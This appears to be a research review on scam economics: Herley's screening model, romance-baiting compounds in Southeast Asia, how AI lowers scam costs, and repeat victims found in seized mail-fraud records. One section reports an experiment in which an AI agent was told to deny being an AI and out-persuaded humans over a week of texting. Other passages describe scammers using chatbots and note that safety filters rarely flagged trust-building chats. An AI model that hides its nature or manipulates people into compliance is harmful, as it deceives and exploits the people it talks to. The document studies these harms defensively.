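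Scammers also have practical reasons to mention Nigeria. Some victims travel to meet their supposed partners, and Umbres recounts a story he once heard about fraudsters who received an American in government offices, one of them posing as a minister. A Nigerian who claimed to be Romanian would struggle to arrange such a meeting, or to produce Romanian documents and bank accounts. Nigeria also suits the plot because people abroad associate it with oil wealth and corruption.

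A letter could work as a screening device even if scammers only copied it from each other. In the example above, a scammer who sent 10,000 copies of each letter would expect fewer than one payment from either, so he couldn't tell from his own results which was better. He might sensibly copy a letter that seemed to have made someone else rich. If scammers tend to copy profitable letters and abandon unprofitable ones, a good screening letter could spread without anyone understanding why it works. But a mediocre letter could also spread if a few visible successes gave it a good reputation. Finding out which has happened would require comparing the success rates of different letters.

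Umbres proposes checking whether many scammers pretend to be in Nigeria when they are somewhere else. If they do, they must think the claim helps, which would offer some support for Herley. The investigators in SecurityWeek dealt with fraudsters who stole goods using fake payment notices, and found that almost all of them wanted the goods sent to a Nigerian address. That fits the simpler explanation that scammers mention Nigeria because they are there, but it is only weak evidence about where the people who write letters about lost fortunes are.

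*Seeing Beyond the Surface, Understanding and Tracking Fraudulent Cyber Activities* (2010) reports interviews with fraudsters in Nigerian cybercafés, who said that gullible people become victims. This supports Herley's assumption that scammers value gullibility, but it doesn't show that they design their letters to attract gullible people.

### Do people who reply usually pay?

If self-selection works, a large share of the people who respond to an advance-fee letter should go on to lose money. *It's All Over but the Crying* (2015) provides some of the few figures on this. Modic and Anderson analysed 6,609 responses to an online questionnaire about ten common frauds, which they had advertised in a BBC website article.

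For advance-fee fraud, 66 people said they had found an offer plausible, 146 had responded to one, and 57 had lost something. That is about 39 losses per 100 responses, which does not fit the idea that scammers are overwhelmed by useless replies. But some frauds had higher ratios without an absurd opening story, with 80 losses per 100 responses for auction fraud, 73 for fake share tips and 55 for counterfeit goods. The ratio was lower for phishing, at 22, and fake antivirus scans, at 15.

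These comparisons are only a rough guide. Responding to a fake auction often means paying straight away, whereas responding to a letter about an inheritance only starts a conversation. Modic and Anderson counted losses of time and hope as well as money. Their respondents had chosen to take part, and about three-quarters had a university degree. More importantly, Herley's claim is about different letters for the same scam. Testing it would require the numbers of replies and payments, and the labour cost, for each version.

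University of Plymouth's *Mass marketing scams* describes a study in which people were less willing to respond to a prize offer when it mentioned an activation fee. A scammer could discourage people who will never pay by announcing the fee at the start, but the classic inheritance letter leaves it until later. That may be a wasted opportunity to screen, or the scammer may expect some people to pay only after becoming attached to the promised fortune. Herley's model doesn't help decide between these explanations, because it treats people as viable or not before the conversation begins.

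### How scammers treat the people who reply

Researchers can pose as victims to observe how scammers screen their targets. Chen, Wang and Edwards (2022) built a mail server that replies to scam emails automatically. In a month-long experiment, the server received 150 messages from 130 scammers, so most wrote back only once.

Robinson and Edwards (2024), in *Fraudsters target the elderly*, used the same system to test what kind of victim scammers prefer. They randomly assigned scammers to one of four invented characters or to a control system that sent generic replies. "Doris" was a kind, trusting widow who struggled with technology. The other characters were a naive young person, a polite business professional and a rude middle-aged man. Scammers answered 21.2% of the 1,399 replies that reached their mailboxes. The rate ranged from 18% for the young person to 23% for Doris, a difference that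 chance could easily explain.

Differences appeared later, in the number of messages scammers sent. Those who answered Doris or the business professional sent 5.5 on average, compared with 5.2 for the young person, 4.0 for the control system and 3.6 for the rude man. Only the difference between Doris and the control was statistically significant (p = 0.027), and it would not have been if Robinson and Edwards had corrected for making four comparisons. Doris also differed from the others in many ways besides age, so the study can't show that her age made the difference. It is therefore weak evidence for the claim in its title, but it fits the idea that scammers keep judging people after the first reply.

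The scammers' low response rate is harder to interpret. Herley assumes that a scammer writes back to almost everyone who replies, which makes the opening letter his main chance to screen people. Yet the scammers in this study ignored nearly four-fifths of the replies. Some may have abandoned their mailboxes, missed the message, or decided that the reply looked fake.

Some evidence supports the last explanation. Bajaj and Edwards (2023) found that replies written by ChatGPT markedly increased scammers' response rate compared with a control. If every silent scammer had abandoned the account, better writing would have made no difference. *Active countermeasures for email fraud* (2023) reports a response rate of 32–34% for the ChatGPT replies, and over 1,000 messages from more than 250 scammers. In a later project, *Send to which account?* (2025), 48.7% of scammers answered the first message.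 The projects found their scammers at different times and in different ways, so only the comparison within Bajaj and Edwards's experiment shows the effect of the writing.

Scammers may also screen people during the conversation. Robinson and Edwards noticed that several scammers insisted they were not scammers, which most people would find suspicious, and suggest that this could weed out less gullible targets. These denials could also just be clumsy. Herley's argument can make any mistake look strategic, but transcripts alone can't show which mistakes are deliberate.

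### Later theory

Later models keep Herley's central idea that scammers weigh the expected gain from a person against the cost of pursuing them. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) applies it to phishers who can't observe people's characteristics in advance. These phishers proceed only if the expected revenue from a random person covers the cost. This resembles Herley's condition for pursuing everyone, except that the phishers can also choose how much time to spend on each attempt.

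*The Economics of Scams* (Miles and Pyne, 2017) considers how scammers affect one another. In its model, failed attempts by unskilled scammers put potential victims on their guard before a skilled scammer reaches them. Policing that deters only the unskilled could therefore increase the number of victims. This complicates Herley's account, in which the density of viable targets stays the same however many bad letters people receive. If people learn to recognise fraud from ridiculous letters, the weak scammers Umbres describes may make the public less vulnerable to skilled ones.

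*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) develops Herley's suggestion that defenders could make fraud unprofitable by adding decoys who look like victims but never pay. In the paper's simulation, a scammer doesn't know whether he is talking to a real victim or an AI decoy. He first estimates the probability of a decoy from how common decoys are, then revises it after each message using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from new evidence. He can continue, probe for inconsistencies or give up.

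When 30% of the people he talked to were decoys, the scammer earned an average of 28 points per conversation, gaining about 53 from each real victim and losing about 32 on each decoy. His average profit became negative once the share of decoys reached somewhere between 55% and 60%. He also became much more cautious as decoys became more common, abandoning under 1% of conversations when 5% of people were decoys and 77.6% when 80% were.

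This supports the logic of Herley's argument, but it doesn't show how real scammers behave. Satyam and colleagues chose many of the payoffs and probabilities themselves, and they warn against reading the threshold as a forecast. In their model, the scammer loses nothing by talking to genuine victims, and about half of them pay. In Herley's account, most of the wasted effort goes on ordinary people who reply and then back out, so the level of decoys that would make a real scam unprofitable might be quite different.

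### When a believable message works better

Many advance-fee scammers have moved away from far-fetched letters. *Scambaiter* (Park, Jones and colleagues, 2014) describes a shift from simple emails sent to everyone towards more sophisticated scams aimed at users of dating sites and classified advertisements. Jakobsson's *How Vulnerable Are We to Scams?* found that typical users considered recent scam messages, many of them targeted, substantially more credible than traditional ones. It argues that targeting makes a scam believable to more people and increases its yield.

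This is compatible with Herley's model if scammers now have other ways to find likely victims. Someone who advertises a camera for sale has shown that they own something worth stealing and expect messages from strangers. Most other people will never see the scammer's message, so he has less need for an absurd story to put them off.

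## How do romance scammers choose whom to pursue, and what does AI change?

In romance-baiting fraud, a stranger befriends or courts someone online, often for weeks, and then steers them into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. Many people call it "pig butchering", but some researchers avoid the name because it demeans the victims. This scam takes far more conversation than one based on an inheritance letter, so a scammer who misjudges a target wastes much more effort.

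For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Criminal syndicates house their workers in these compounds and often hold them by force. The interviewees included 115 low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking, and 30 people in other roles, such as team leader, smuggler or money launderer. The team found interviewees partly through charities and survivor networks and spoke only to people who were physically safe, so the sample probably over-represents people who had left the compounds.

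The scam has three stages, which Gressel and colleagues call hook, line and sinker. In the first, workers contact large numbers of strangers through dating profiles or texts that look like wrong numbers. In the second, they build trust by sending friendly messages every day for weeks or months, usually posing as someone attractive and wealthy. In the third, a senior specialist takes over and persuades the victim to invest on a website the syndicate controls. The site shows fake profits and often lets the victim withdraw a little money. When the victim later tries to withdraw more, the scammers demand made-up fees, much as in an advance-fee fraud.

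In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff, or about 260 people, worked on the first two stages, finding and befriending targets. The other 40 or so handled the rest of the scam, along with management, money laundering and technical work. Other divisions may be organised differently, but insiders consistently said that low-level workers talked to the targets and senior staff took the money.

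### Screening during the conversation

According to the insiders, syndicates judge people on whether they have money and whether they seem lonely, trusting or otherwise susceptible. Workers gather basic facts in the first few conversations, and the team then decides whether to continue. Most screening happens before the syndicate has spent weeks on someone, but workers also drop people later if they rarely reply or keep expressing doubts. Money and susceptibility match two of the conditions for a viable target in Herley's model, which also requires that the scammer can get the money out.

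A far-fetched inheritance letter puts off skeptical recipients before anyone has to talk to them. A friendly text puts off far fewer people, so a reply reveals less, and the worker has to spend time finding out more. The conversation may also change the person, so someone who seems trusting after three weeks of daily attention may have been much warier at the start.

The interviews show which signs the syndicates look for, but not how well those signs predict payment. A syndicate that drops all sceptical people never learns how many would eventually have paid. To find out, it would have to keep pursuing some of the people it normally drops.

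### A week of texting with an AI

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could do the trust-building. They told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text two strangers on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One stranger was a person and the other was an AI agent that conversed using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed a plan adapted from scammers' manuals. Participants did not know that either stranger was an AI, and the agent had instructions to deny being one.

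On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46%) complied with the AI's request and about four (18%) with the human's. *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that participants also trusted the AI more, rating it 3.78 out of 5 on average and the human 3.31, and that only one worked out unaided that they were talking to an AI. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The clues were apparently there, but people who assume they are texting a human have little reason to look for them.

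The difference in compliance is less certain than it looks from the percentages. Ten people complied with the AI and four with the human, but the same people received both requests, so the significance depends on how many complied with only one partner. By an exact test, the difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI. The difference in trust is clearer (p = 0.007).

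The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity app that it presented as its own work. The researchers used different apps because identical requests would have looked suspicious, but some people who would happily try a friend's project have no interest in puzzles. Swapping the apps for half of the participants would have separated the effect of the app from the effect of the partner.

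According to Gressel and colleagues, the human partners were people from the first author's university with six hours of training, although Greenberg describes the human partner as an expert in romance scams. They lacked a real scammer's months of practice, and nobody was threatening them with violence if they failed. The result therefore shows that the AI did better than briefly trained novices. The expert persuaders in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues were a much harder test, but those conversations typically lasted minutes and were about politics or a charity.

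Of the 32 people who enrolled, ten withdrew, citing a lack of time or interest. Each withdrawal removed a person from both sides of the comparison, so the withdrawals don't obviously favour either partner, but they probably raised both compliance rates. If none of the ten would have installed either app, the rates among everyone enrolled would be about 31% and 13%. Real targets also lose interest, and unlike the participants, they aren't required to chat for 15 minutes a day.

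The participants came from a university community and its networks, and the researchers screened out people in severe distress. Gressel and colleagues argue that they were probably more digitally literate than typical victims, so the threat to vulnerable people may be greater. That is plausible, but the participants had also volunteered to befriend strangers, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than investing one's savings, both of which may have raised compliance. The 46% could therefore be too high or too low as a guide to real scams. It is also a compliance rate, not an average effect, because no control group received the request without a week of conversation first.

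Like the trials of political and financial persuasion, the experiment did not test target selection, because neither partner could drop an unpromising participant. A real syndicate would have chosen its targets before most of this work began.

### What cheaper conversation does

In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) argue that human-run scams are limited by the labour of persuading people who reply, not by the number of replies. One scammer could hold hundreds or thousands of conversations at once if a language model did that labour. They also expect more people to fall for a subtle, adaptable chatbot than for a letter from a Nigerian prince.

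In Herley's terms, a more convincing scammer increases the density of viable targets, while cheaper conversation reduces the cost of pursuing someone who never pays. The lower cost would increase the harm even if scammers became no more convincing.

The scammer in the earlier example ranks a viable target above a non-viable person 90% of the time, in a population where 1 person in 100 is viable. When a success earns nine times what a failure costs, he profits most by pursuing 34% of viable targets and about 1.6% of all people. If a failure costs a tenth as much and nothing else changes, he profits most by pursuing 80% of viable targets and 17.5% of all people.

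The table applies the same model to 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom are viable. The last column assumes the original cost but a scammer with better judgement. Profits are in units of the original cost of a failure.

| | Original cost | One-tenth of the cost | One-hundredth of the cost | Original cost, better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from a success ÷ cost of a failure | 9 | 90 | 900 | 9 |
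| How often he ranks people correctly | 90% | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| Viable targets pursued | 340 | 800 | 980 | 820 |
| Other people pursued | 1,290 | 16,700 | 61,600 | 870 |
| Viable share of those pursued | 21% | 4.6% | 1.6% | 49% |
| Profit | 1,800 | 5,600 | 8,200 | 6,500 |

A tenfold fall in cost more than doubles the number of victims and triples the profit, although the scammer is no more persuasive and no better at judging people. He can afford to pursue more people who turn out not to be viable. This lowers the viable share of the people he pursues, so his lift falls from 21 to less than 5. A low lift is therefore reassuring only if he also approaches few people.

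A scammer with better judgement finds about as many victims as one whose conversations cost a tenth as much, but approaches only a tenth as many people. Someone monitoring complaints would be much more likely to notice the scammer with the cheaper conversations.

As conversation gets cheaper, screening also becomes less valuable. At the original cost, a scammer who pursued everyone would lose heavily. At one-hundredth of that cost, he would make about 8,000 units, only 3% less than if he screened. If he did pursue everyone, the average effect measured on randomly chosen people would predict his success per approach fairly well, but the total harm would depend on how many people he could reach.

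The estimates above assume that the whole cost of a failed pursuit falls. If conversation makes up 87% of that cost and only conversation becomes ten times cheaper, the total cost would fall by a factor of 4.6, and the scammer would pursue about 67% of viable targets and 9% of all people. The 87% is borrowed from the staffing figure, which may not match the division of costs.

Schneier and Raghavan suggest that AI could also improve targeting, because scammers can combine a language model with the detailed personal records that data brokers sell. If so, a scammer could hold more conversations while wasting less effort on unlikely victims.

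### Costs that remain

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that syndicates trust only their most skilled people with the final stage of the scam, because one mistake can waste weeks of work. The researchers expect humans to keep this job even if AI takes over the earlier conversations. If these specialists can handle only a fixed number of victims, automating the earlier conversations will produce more candidates than they have time for. The syndicate would then have to choose among people who already trust it, and would presumably start with the richest. Syndicates might therefore still select their targets, but later in the scam.

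A partly automated scam in Cambodia selected its targets in several ways. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), its operators aimed social media advertisements for a fake dating service at Indonesian men interested in luxury. Men then selected themselves by responding to the advertisements. An AI chatbot posing as a receptionist sent them to a messaging app, where human staff, helped by AI, continued the conversation. The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed how much money they hoped to take from each target at the end. The operation may have been in contact with hundreds of people at a time, but OpenAI could not verify this because its evidence came mainly from what the scammers typed.

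Scammers also need a way to collect the money. Herley points out that thieves can steal bank passwords by the million, but to empty the accounts they have to recruit and manage "mules", people who move the stolen money for them. A language model makes it cheaper to chat with victims but does little to reduce the cost of using mules.

Detection may become a bigger problem for scammers as conversation gets cheaper. In the table, when the cost falls tenfold, the scammer pursues about 15,000 more people who will never pay, and any of them might report him. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta banned over 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. But stricter enforcement also locks out innocent users, which makes platforms reluctant to go further.

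Automatic filters help little during the friendly part of the scam. Gressel and colleagues ran three filters on 250 invented week-long conversations that covered only the first two stages. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of tax-scam conversations but only 2% of the romance-baiting ones, and innocent messages triggered those few flags. The conversation may contain nothing suspicious until someone mentions money, and a human can take over before then.

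AI companies say their protections have improved since the experiment. Anthropic told Greenberg that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, responded appropriately throughout 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers complete scams, including the request for money, rather than the trust-building they had studied.

### Is AI cheaper than forced labour?

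From late 2024 into 2025, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI. All said workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, polish them and draft replies. None reported a syndicate that had fully automated the trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a model.

This had apparently not changed by July 2026. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told Greenberg that syndicates get workers for free and sometimes make money by ransoming them at the end of their time in a compound. "It may be that they don't yet feel forced to automate," he said. This is an expert's interpretation, not a new comparison of prices. Gressel and colleagues had already noted that the price of using models was falling.

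If workers cost a syndicate almost nothing, AI can't save it much on wages. But workers' time is still limited, and hours spent on hopeless targets leave less time for promising ones. AI can ease this constraint by letting each worker talk to more people.

AP's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a trafficked worker who posed as a young Singaporean woman at a scam centre in Myanmar. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a month. On a typical shift, he used software built on American AI models to chat with more than 100 people at once. He had four days to make each person fall in love, so the syndicate limited the time it spent on each target even with this software.

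Specialised suppliers have sold such software to scammers. Di Girolamo (2026), in *Deceptive by Design*, worked with AP to examine products that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. One managed conversations across 15 platforms, sent AI-generated replies, tracked targets and let workers pass them to one another. Another monitored the workers and analysed changes in the mood of targets' replies, probably to check whether workers were meeting their quotas. The supplier of both shut down in December 2025. The features alone do not show how much they increased the number of victims.

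Other evidence from 2026 also suggests that AI is supplementing forced labour more than replacing it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to create personas and translate messages, but also to advertise jobs for "chatters" and record workers' debts and fines. Satellite images obtained by AP show at least 25 new compounds built in Myanmar since a crackdown in autumn 2025, which suggests that syndicates still need workers.

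Even so, officials and analysts believe AI is already widening the scams' reach. Interpol officials quoted in Bloomberg's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims* (2026) say that inexpensive AI tools let criminals target more people, and do so quickly. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, compared scams that had visible financial links to sellers of AI tools with scams that did not. Operations with such links took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for those without, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. The linked operations also generated 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others, according to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*.

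The linked operations therefore took about 4.5 times as much money through nine times as many transfers. If both groups ran for similar lengths of time, the linked operations' average transfer was about half as large. Scammers may have pursued less lucrative targets because conversation had become cheaper, or victims may have paid in smaller instalments. AI may not have caused the higher takings, since large, successful operations can more easily afford new tools.

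AI may make more difference to fraudsters who have no captive workforce. Herley describes a scammer who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in 1,000. If he starts with only $10,000, he has about a 61% chance of running out of money before he finds a single victim. If AI cut the cost of each attempt to $2, that chance would fall below 1%. Many people who can't afford to start a scam today might then find it worth trying.

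Scammers who use AI to talk to victims would also be harder to find. Erin West, a former California prosecutor who now runs an anti-scam organisation, told Greenberg that investigators learn about the industry mainly through the compounds. She said that with AI handling the conversations, scammers could work from a two-bedroom apartment.

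## Are the same people deceived repeatedly?

If a few people are much more susceptible to fraud than everyone else, people who have paid a fraudster once should be far more likely than average to pay again. Being defrauded more than once, whether by the same offender or different ones, is called repeat victimisation.

Surveys are a poor way to measure how often the same people are defrauded. People forget small payments, never realise that someone cheated them, or are too embarrassed to say so. Victims aged 55 or over are less likely than younger ones to admit being defrauded. Offenders' records avoid this problem, because a fraudster who wants more money needs to know who has already paid.

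The US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates crimes that use the mail, seized the customer databases of four mail-fraud businesses. Two sold fake psychic readings, and two told people they had won a prize but had to pay a fee to collect it. Between them, the businesses operated from 1999 to 2018. The databases logged each customer's name, address and payments.

Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023), in *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, linked the four databases. Misspelt names and addresses made this difficult, so they trained a matching program on hand-labelled pairs of records. They estimate that 0.4% of the resulting identities combined records from different people, and that at least 2.9% belonged to someone who already appeared under another identity. Missed matches make one repeat victim look like two people, so the study probably understates repeat victimisation slightly.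 The final dataset contained 1,383,755 people in the United States, who had made 11.9 million payments totalling $347 million.

### A few people made most of the payments

A later article on the same data, *Using Scammers' Data* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2025), reports that 62% of victims responded more than once. The 8.8% who responded more than 20 times lost an average of $1,771 each. According to the 2023 report, this group averaged 59 payments each and supplied 62% of the businesses' revenue. The 38% of victims who paid only once lost an average of $22 each and supplied 3% of the revenue.

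The heaviest payers lost more than other victims because they paid more often. Their payments averaged about $30, compared with $29 for all victims.

The table shows how many times people paid. The last column, calculated from the rounded shares, gives the proportion who paid again among everyone who had paid at least that many times.

| Number of payments | Share of victims | Chance of paying again after this many |
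|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 62% |
| 2 | 15% | 76% |
| 3 | 9% | 81% |
| 4 | 6% | 84% |
| 5 to 10 | 15% | |
| 11 to 20 | 8% | |
| More than 20 | 9% | |

The victims received an unknown number of further letters, in some cases over many years, so these are not repeat-compliance rates like those in the bank-caller example, where each person received exactly one more call. Someone with only a 1% chance of answering each letter has a 63% chance of answering at least one of the next hundred.

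A hundred letters is not many for a scam victim to receive. Langton and colleagues interviewed three former victims and two adult children of victims, and most of them described three to five pieces of scam mail a day, which is more than a thousand a year. A person who received a thousand letters and paid 59 times would have ignored 94% of them. The records show that losses were concentrated in a few people, but they don't include how many letters those people received, so we can't tell how likely they were to fall for any one letter.

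### Age and different kinds of scam

The psychic businesses asked customers for their dates of birth, supposedly to improve the readings, so the researchers knew the ages of 960,295 victims. People in their 80s made up 15% of this group but accounted for 27% of the payments and 30% of the losses.

*Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (DeLiema, Langton et al., 2024) found that people in their 70s and 80s who had paid once were 9% more likely than those in their 50s to pay again, while people aged 18 to 29 were 24% less likely. These differences are relative. If victims in their 50s had a 50% chance of paying again, those in their 70s and 80s would have about a 54.5% chance, not 59%.

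The National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers' Own Records* (2025) calls it a definitive conclusion that older victims suffered more incidents and lost more money. This fairly describes the payments, but, as the article notes, the databases do not record letters that people ignored. The businesses may have written to older people more often, in which case older people would have paid more often even if they were no more likely to answer each letter.

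Compared with victims in their 50s, people in their 60s and 70s had higher odds of falling for more than one type of scam, but people aged 80 or over had lower odds. So although the oldest victims were more likely to keep paying, they were less likely to pay for both psychic readings and prizes.

Only 10% of all victims paid both a prize business and a psychic, but that overlap is far larger than chance would produce. At most 591,000 people paid one of the prize businesses, and about 138,000 of them, or at least 23%, also paid a psychic. Less than 0.5% of the country's roughly 250 million adults paid one of the psychics, so people who paid for a prize were about 50 times as likely as a random adult to have paid a psychic too. Either many of the same people were susceptible to both stories, or both kinds of business were writing to the same people.

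### Why would someone pay again?

Some people may have been more susceptible all along, in which case the first payment only identifies them. Alternatively, the payment itself may raise a person's risk. It may put their name on a list, so that more fraudsters write to them. It may also leave them wanting to recover their losses, or reluctant to give up on a prize they have already paid for. One former victim told Langton and colleagues of suspecting fraud but being so addicted to daydreaming about the winnings that the suspicion made no difference.

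The rising percentages in the table fit both explanations. If some people are more susceptible from the start, the least susceptible tend to stop after one or two payments, so those who remain are increasingly susceptible. If each payment raises the risk of the next, the percentages would rise even if everyone had started out equally susceptible.

The time between payments is ambiguous for a similar reason. On average, 201 days passed between a victim's first and second payments, but only 20 days passed between payments after the twentieth. Victims may have sped up, or those who paid more than 20 times may have been paying every three weeks from the beginning. The later average leaves out nearly all the slow payers, because someone who pays every 200 days needs about 11 years to make 21 payments. Comparing each person's early intervals with their own later ones would better show whether individuals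 sped up.

The amounts people paid don't answer the question either. People who paid the prize businesses sent $24 the first time and $25 after the twentieth, while psychics' customers sent $20 the first time, $32 the second, and eventually $37. The fraudsters' letters asked for a particular fee, which limited how much the amounts could vary, so people trying to win back losses might not have raised their payments the way gamblers often raise their stakes.

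*The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* (2024) gives some support to both explanations. It surveyed households that had recently answered scam mail and asked about five other kinds of fraud, including investment and romance scams. People who entered sweepstakes or answered calls from unknown numbers had suffered fraud more often, which suggests that exposure matters. Susceptibility seems to matter too, since fraud was also more frequent among people who were lonely or had little money to fall back on. But repeated fraud can leave someone isolated and short of money, and because the survey asked about all this at the same time, it can't show which came first.

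### How a payment puts someone on a list

Fraudsters trade what they call "sucker lists", which name people who have paid scammers before. Court records show that two large American marketing companies, Epsilon and KBM, also supplied fraudsters with names.

Both companies ran databases of customer purchase records contributed by thousands of clients. Software compared one client's customers with everyone else's and listed other people who were likely to respond to that client's letters. Charities could use these lists to find donors, but fraudsters could also use them to find victims, and the records of one fraudster's victims then helped the software find targets for the next fraudster.

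The criminal charge in U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Epsilon Data Management, LLC* (2021) describes how Epsilon employees used data on one fraud's victims to help other fraudsters. Employees called the targets of sweepstakes, astrology and similar letters "opportunity seekers", and many of these people were elderly. One client sent letters from a supposed psychic until a federal court stopped the scheme in November 2014. About a year later, an Epsilon employee offered a prospective client a model built on the psychic's list of victims, and in 2016 staff used the same data for other fraudsters. People who had paid the psychic could therefore be targeted by new frauds after the original one had ended.

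Epsilon admitted selling data on more than 30 million consumers to people running fraudulent schemes, and agreed to pay $150 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*. A jury later convicted two former employees, who received prison sentences of ten and four years. In January 2026, they asked an appeals court to overturn their convictions (Konieczny, 2026, *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions*).

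One of the fraudsters bought nearly 100 lists and took $23.7 million from more than 218,000 people, according to trial figures in *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado). More than 12,000 of them, or about 5.5%, paid him more than 20 times. This is similar to the 8.8% in the seized databases, although that figure counts payments to four businesses. The lists' lift can't be calculated without knowing how many names they contained and how many people would have paid if he had picked names at random.

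KBM's employees also knew what they were selling. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. KBM Group, LLC* (2021), a colleague sent a unit manager samples of a client's letters, which told people they had won $45,000. "Who responds to this stuff??" the manager replied. "Obviously we have those people." The company supplied more than 350,000 names to a single astrology scheme over several years. It later agreed to pay $33.5 million to victims and an $8.5 million criminal penalty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. KBM Group, LLC*.

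Fraudsters also adjusted their mailings to each person's behaviour. Former victims told Langton and colleagues that scam mail dropped quickly once they stopped paying, and one said a scammer gave up after one or two unanswered letters. Five interviews are too few to show how common this was. But if it was common, the people who paid most often also received the most letters, and the payment records would make people's susceptibility look more varied than it was.

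In a recovery scam, a fraudster offers to get back money that the victim has already lost. *Love as Bait*, a review of research on romance scams, describes how the scammer returns posing as a third party who can help. He may instead confess to the scam, claim to have fallen in love for real, and eventually ask for money again. Some of the advance-fee emails mentioned earlier, which promised compensation for a previous scam, also appeal to the victim's hope of recovering money. A recovery scam makes no sense to someone who has never lost money, so the first fraud creates a new risk. The scammer also benefits from selection, because he already knows that the target has believed a stranger and was able to pay.

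### Evidence from later payments

Langton and colleagues also studied more recent victims. Between July 2021 and January 2023, postal inspectors intercepted envelopes of money sent to suspected fraudsters. The readable return addresses came from 2,857 households. Of these, 2,000 (70%) were already in the databases of the four businesses, which had all closed by 2018.

The United States has more than 100 million households, so the 1.38 million people in those databases lived in at most about 1.4% of them. The old records included 70% of later payers. The ratio of these two shares, called the lift, is therefore at least 50. But this lift is per household, not per letter. Households in the records had probably received far more scam mail than others, and inspectors were more likely to catch people who sent many envelopes. The records were also matched by address, and some addresses may have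 had new occupants.

The 70% may not be typical. The inspectors also supplied 1,531 addresses from early 2023, but the researchers excluded these from their experiment because they differed substantially from the rest in how many had paid repeatedly or appeared in the old databases.

The experiment tested whether warnings could stop people from paying again. The researchers randomly assigned addresses to receive a warning letter, the letter followed by a series of leaflets and other mailings, or only their returned payment. Inspectors then watched for new payments over four months.

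Among addresses that received no warning, 8 of the 90 with a single known payment (9%) paid again, compared with 211 of the 676 with a longer history (31%). This difference is much larger than the one between victims in their 50s and victims in their 80s. It would be expected if people differ in susceptibility, but also if people with longer histories were on more lists.

Of the addresses that received the full series of warnings, 23.5% paid again, compared with 28.6% of those that received no warning. That is a reduction of about 18%, although Langton and DeLiema report 22% in *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*. The single letter had a smaller effect. Random assignment makes the comparison fairly convincing, and the result shows that a repeat victim's risk is not completely fixed. But it doesn't show that the first payment raised that risk, since a warning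 could also help someone who had been susceptible all along.

### Which data could separate the explanations?

Researchers could learn much more from a record of every letter each person received, including the ones they ignored. If a woman ignores 50 letters before her first payment and about 50 more before her second, the first payment probably didn't change her. If the first 50 arrived over a year and the next 50 within a month, she is paying more often because her name is on more lists. But if she pays again after only five more letters, she has become more susceptible, perhaps because she wants her money back. The analysis would have to include people who never paid again, since leaving them out would make second payments look easier to get than they were.

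An even better test would compare people who received different numbers of letters for reasons unrelated to their susceptibility. Marketing companies' scores might make this possible. If Epsilon ranked households and sold a list of the top 100,000, the household ranked 100,001st was probably about as susceptible as the one ranked 100,000th but was not on the list. Comparing what households just above and just below the cutoff later paid would show how much harm came from being on the list.

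A university that sends simulated phishing emails has a record of which employees received each one. This record let Hydari and colleagues estimate that lasting differences between employees mattered more than earlier clicks in whether they clicked. Lasting differences are therefore a plausible explanation for repeat payments too, although nobody in the study was trading the names of employees who clicked.

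### What carries over to AI persuasion tests

Most persuasion tests would miss the pattern in the seized records. Victims lost $251 on average, but 38% lost about $22 and 9% lost about $1,771. A test that approaches each person once would record only the first payment, and people who paid more than 20 times incurred nearly all of their losses later. Researchers who approach participants repeatedly, as in the bank-caller example, can also approach everyone the same number of times, which the fraudsters did not do.

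The records also show that a persuader can select susceptible people without understanding why they are susceptible, by keeping a log of who has complied and going back to them. A test that measures only a model's success with new people would therefore underestimate what the model could do with such a log.

The size of the effect in mail fraud can't be applied to AI persuasion. The databases exclude people who received letters but never paid, so they can't show what share of the public is susceptible to mail fraud, let alone to AI. Langton and colleagues also point out that someone who answered only one scam letter may have lost money repeatedly by telephone or online. Mail records may therefore exaggerate how much people differ in susceptibility.

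A form letter is also the same for everyone and cannot answer questions, while an AI can respond to each person's doubts. The AI might persuade many people who would throw the letter away, which would spread the harm more evenly, or it might mainly extract more from people who were already inclined to comply. We cannot tell from mail fraud which is more likely.

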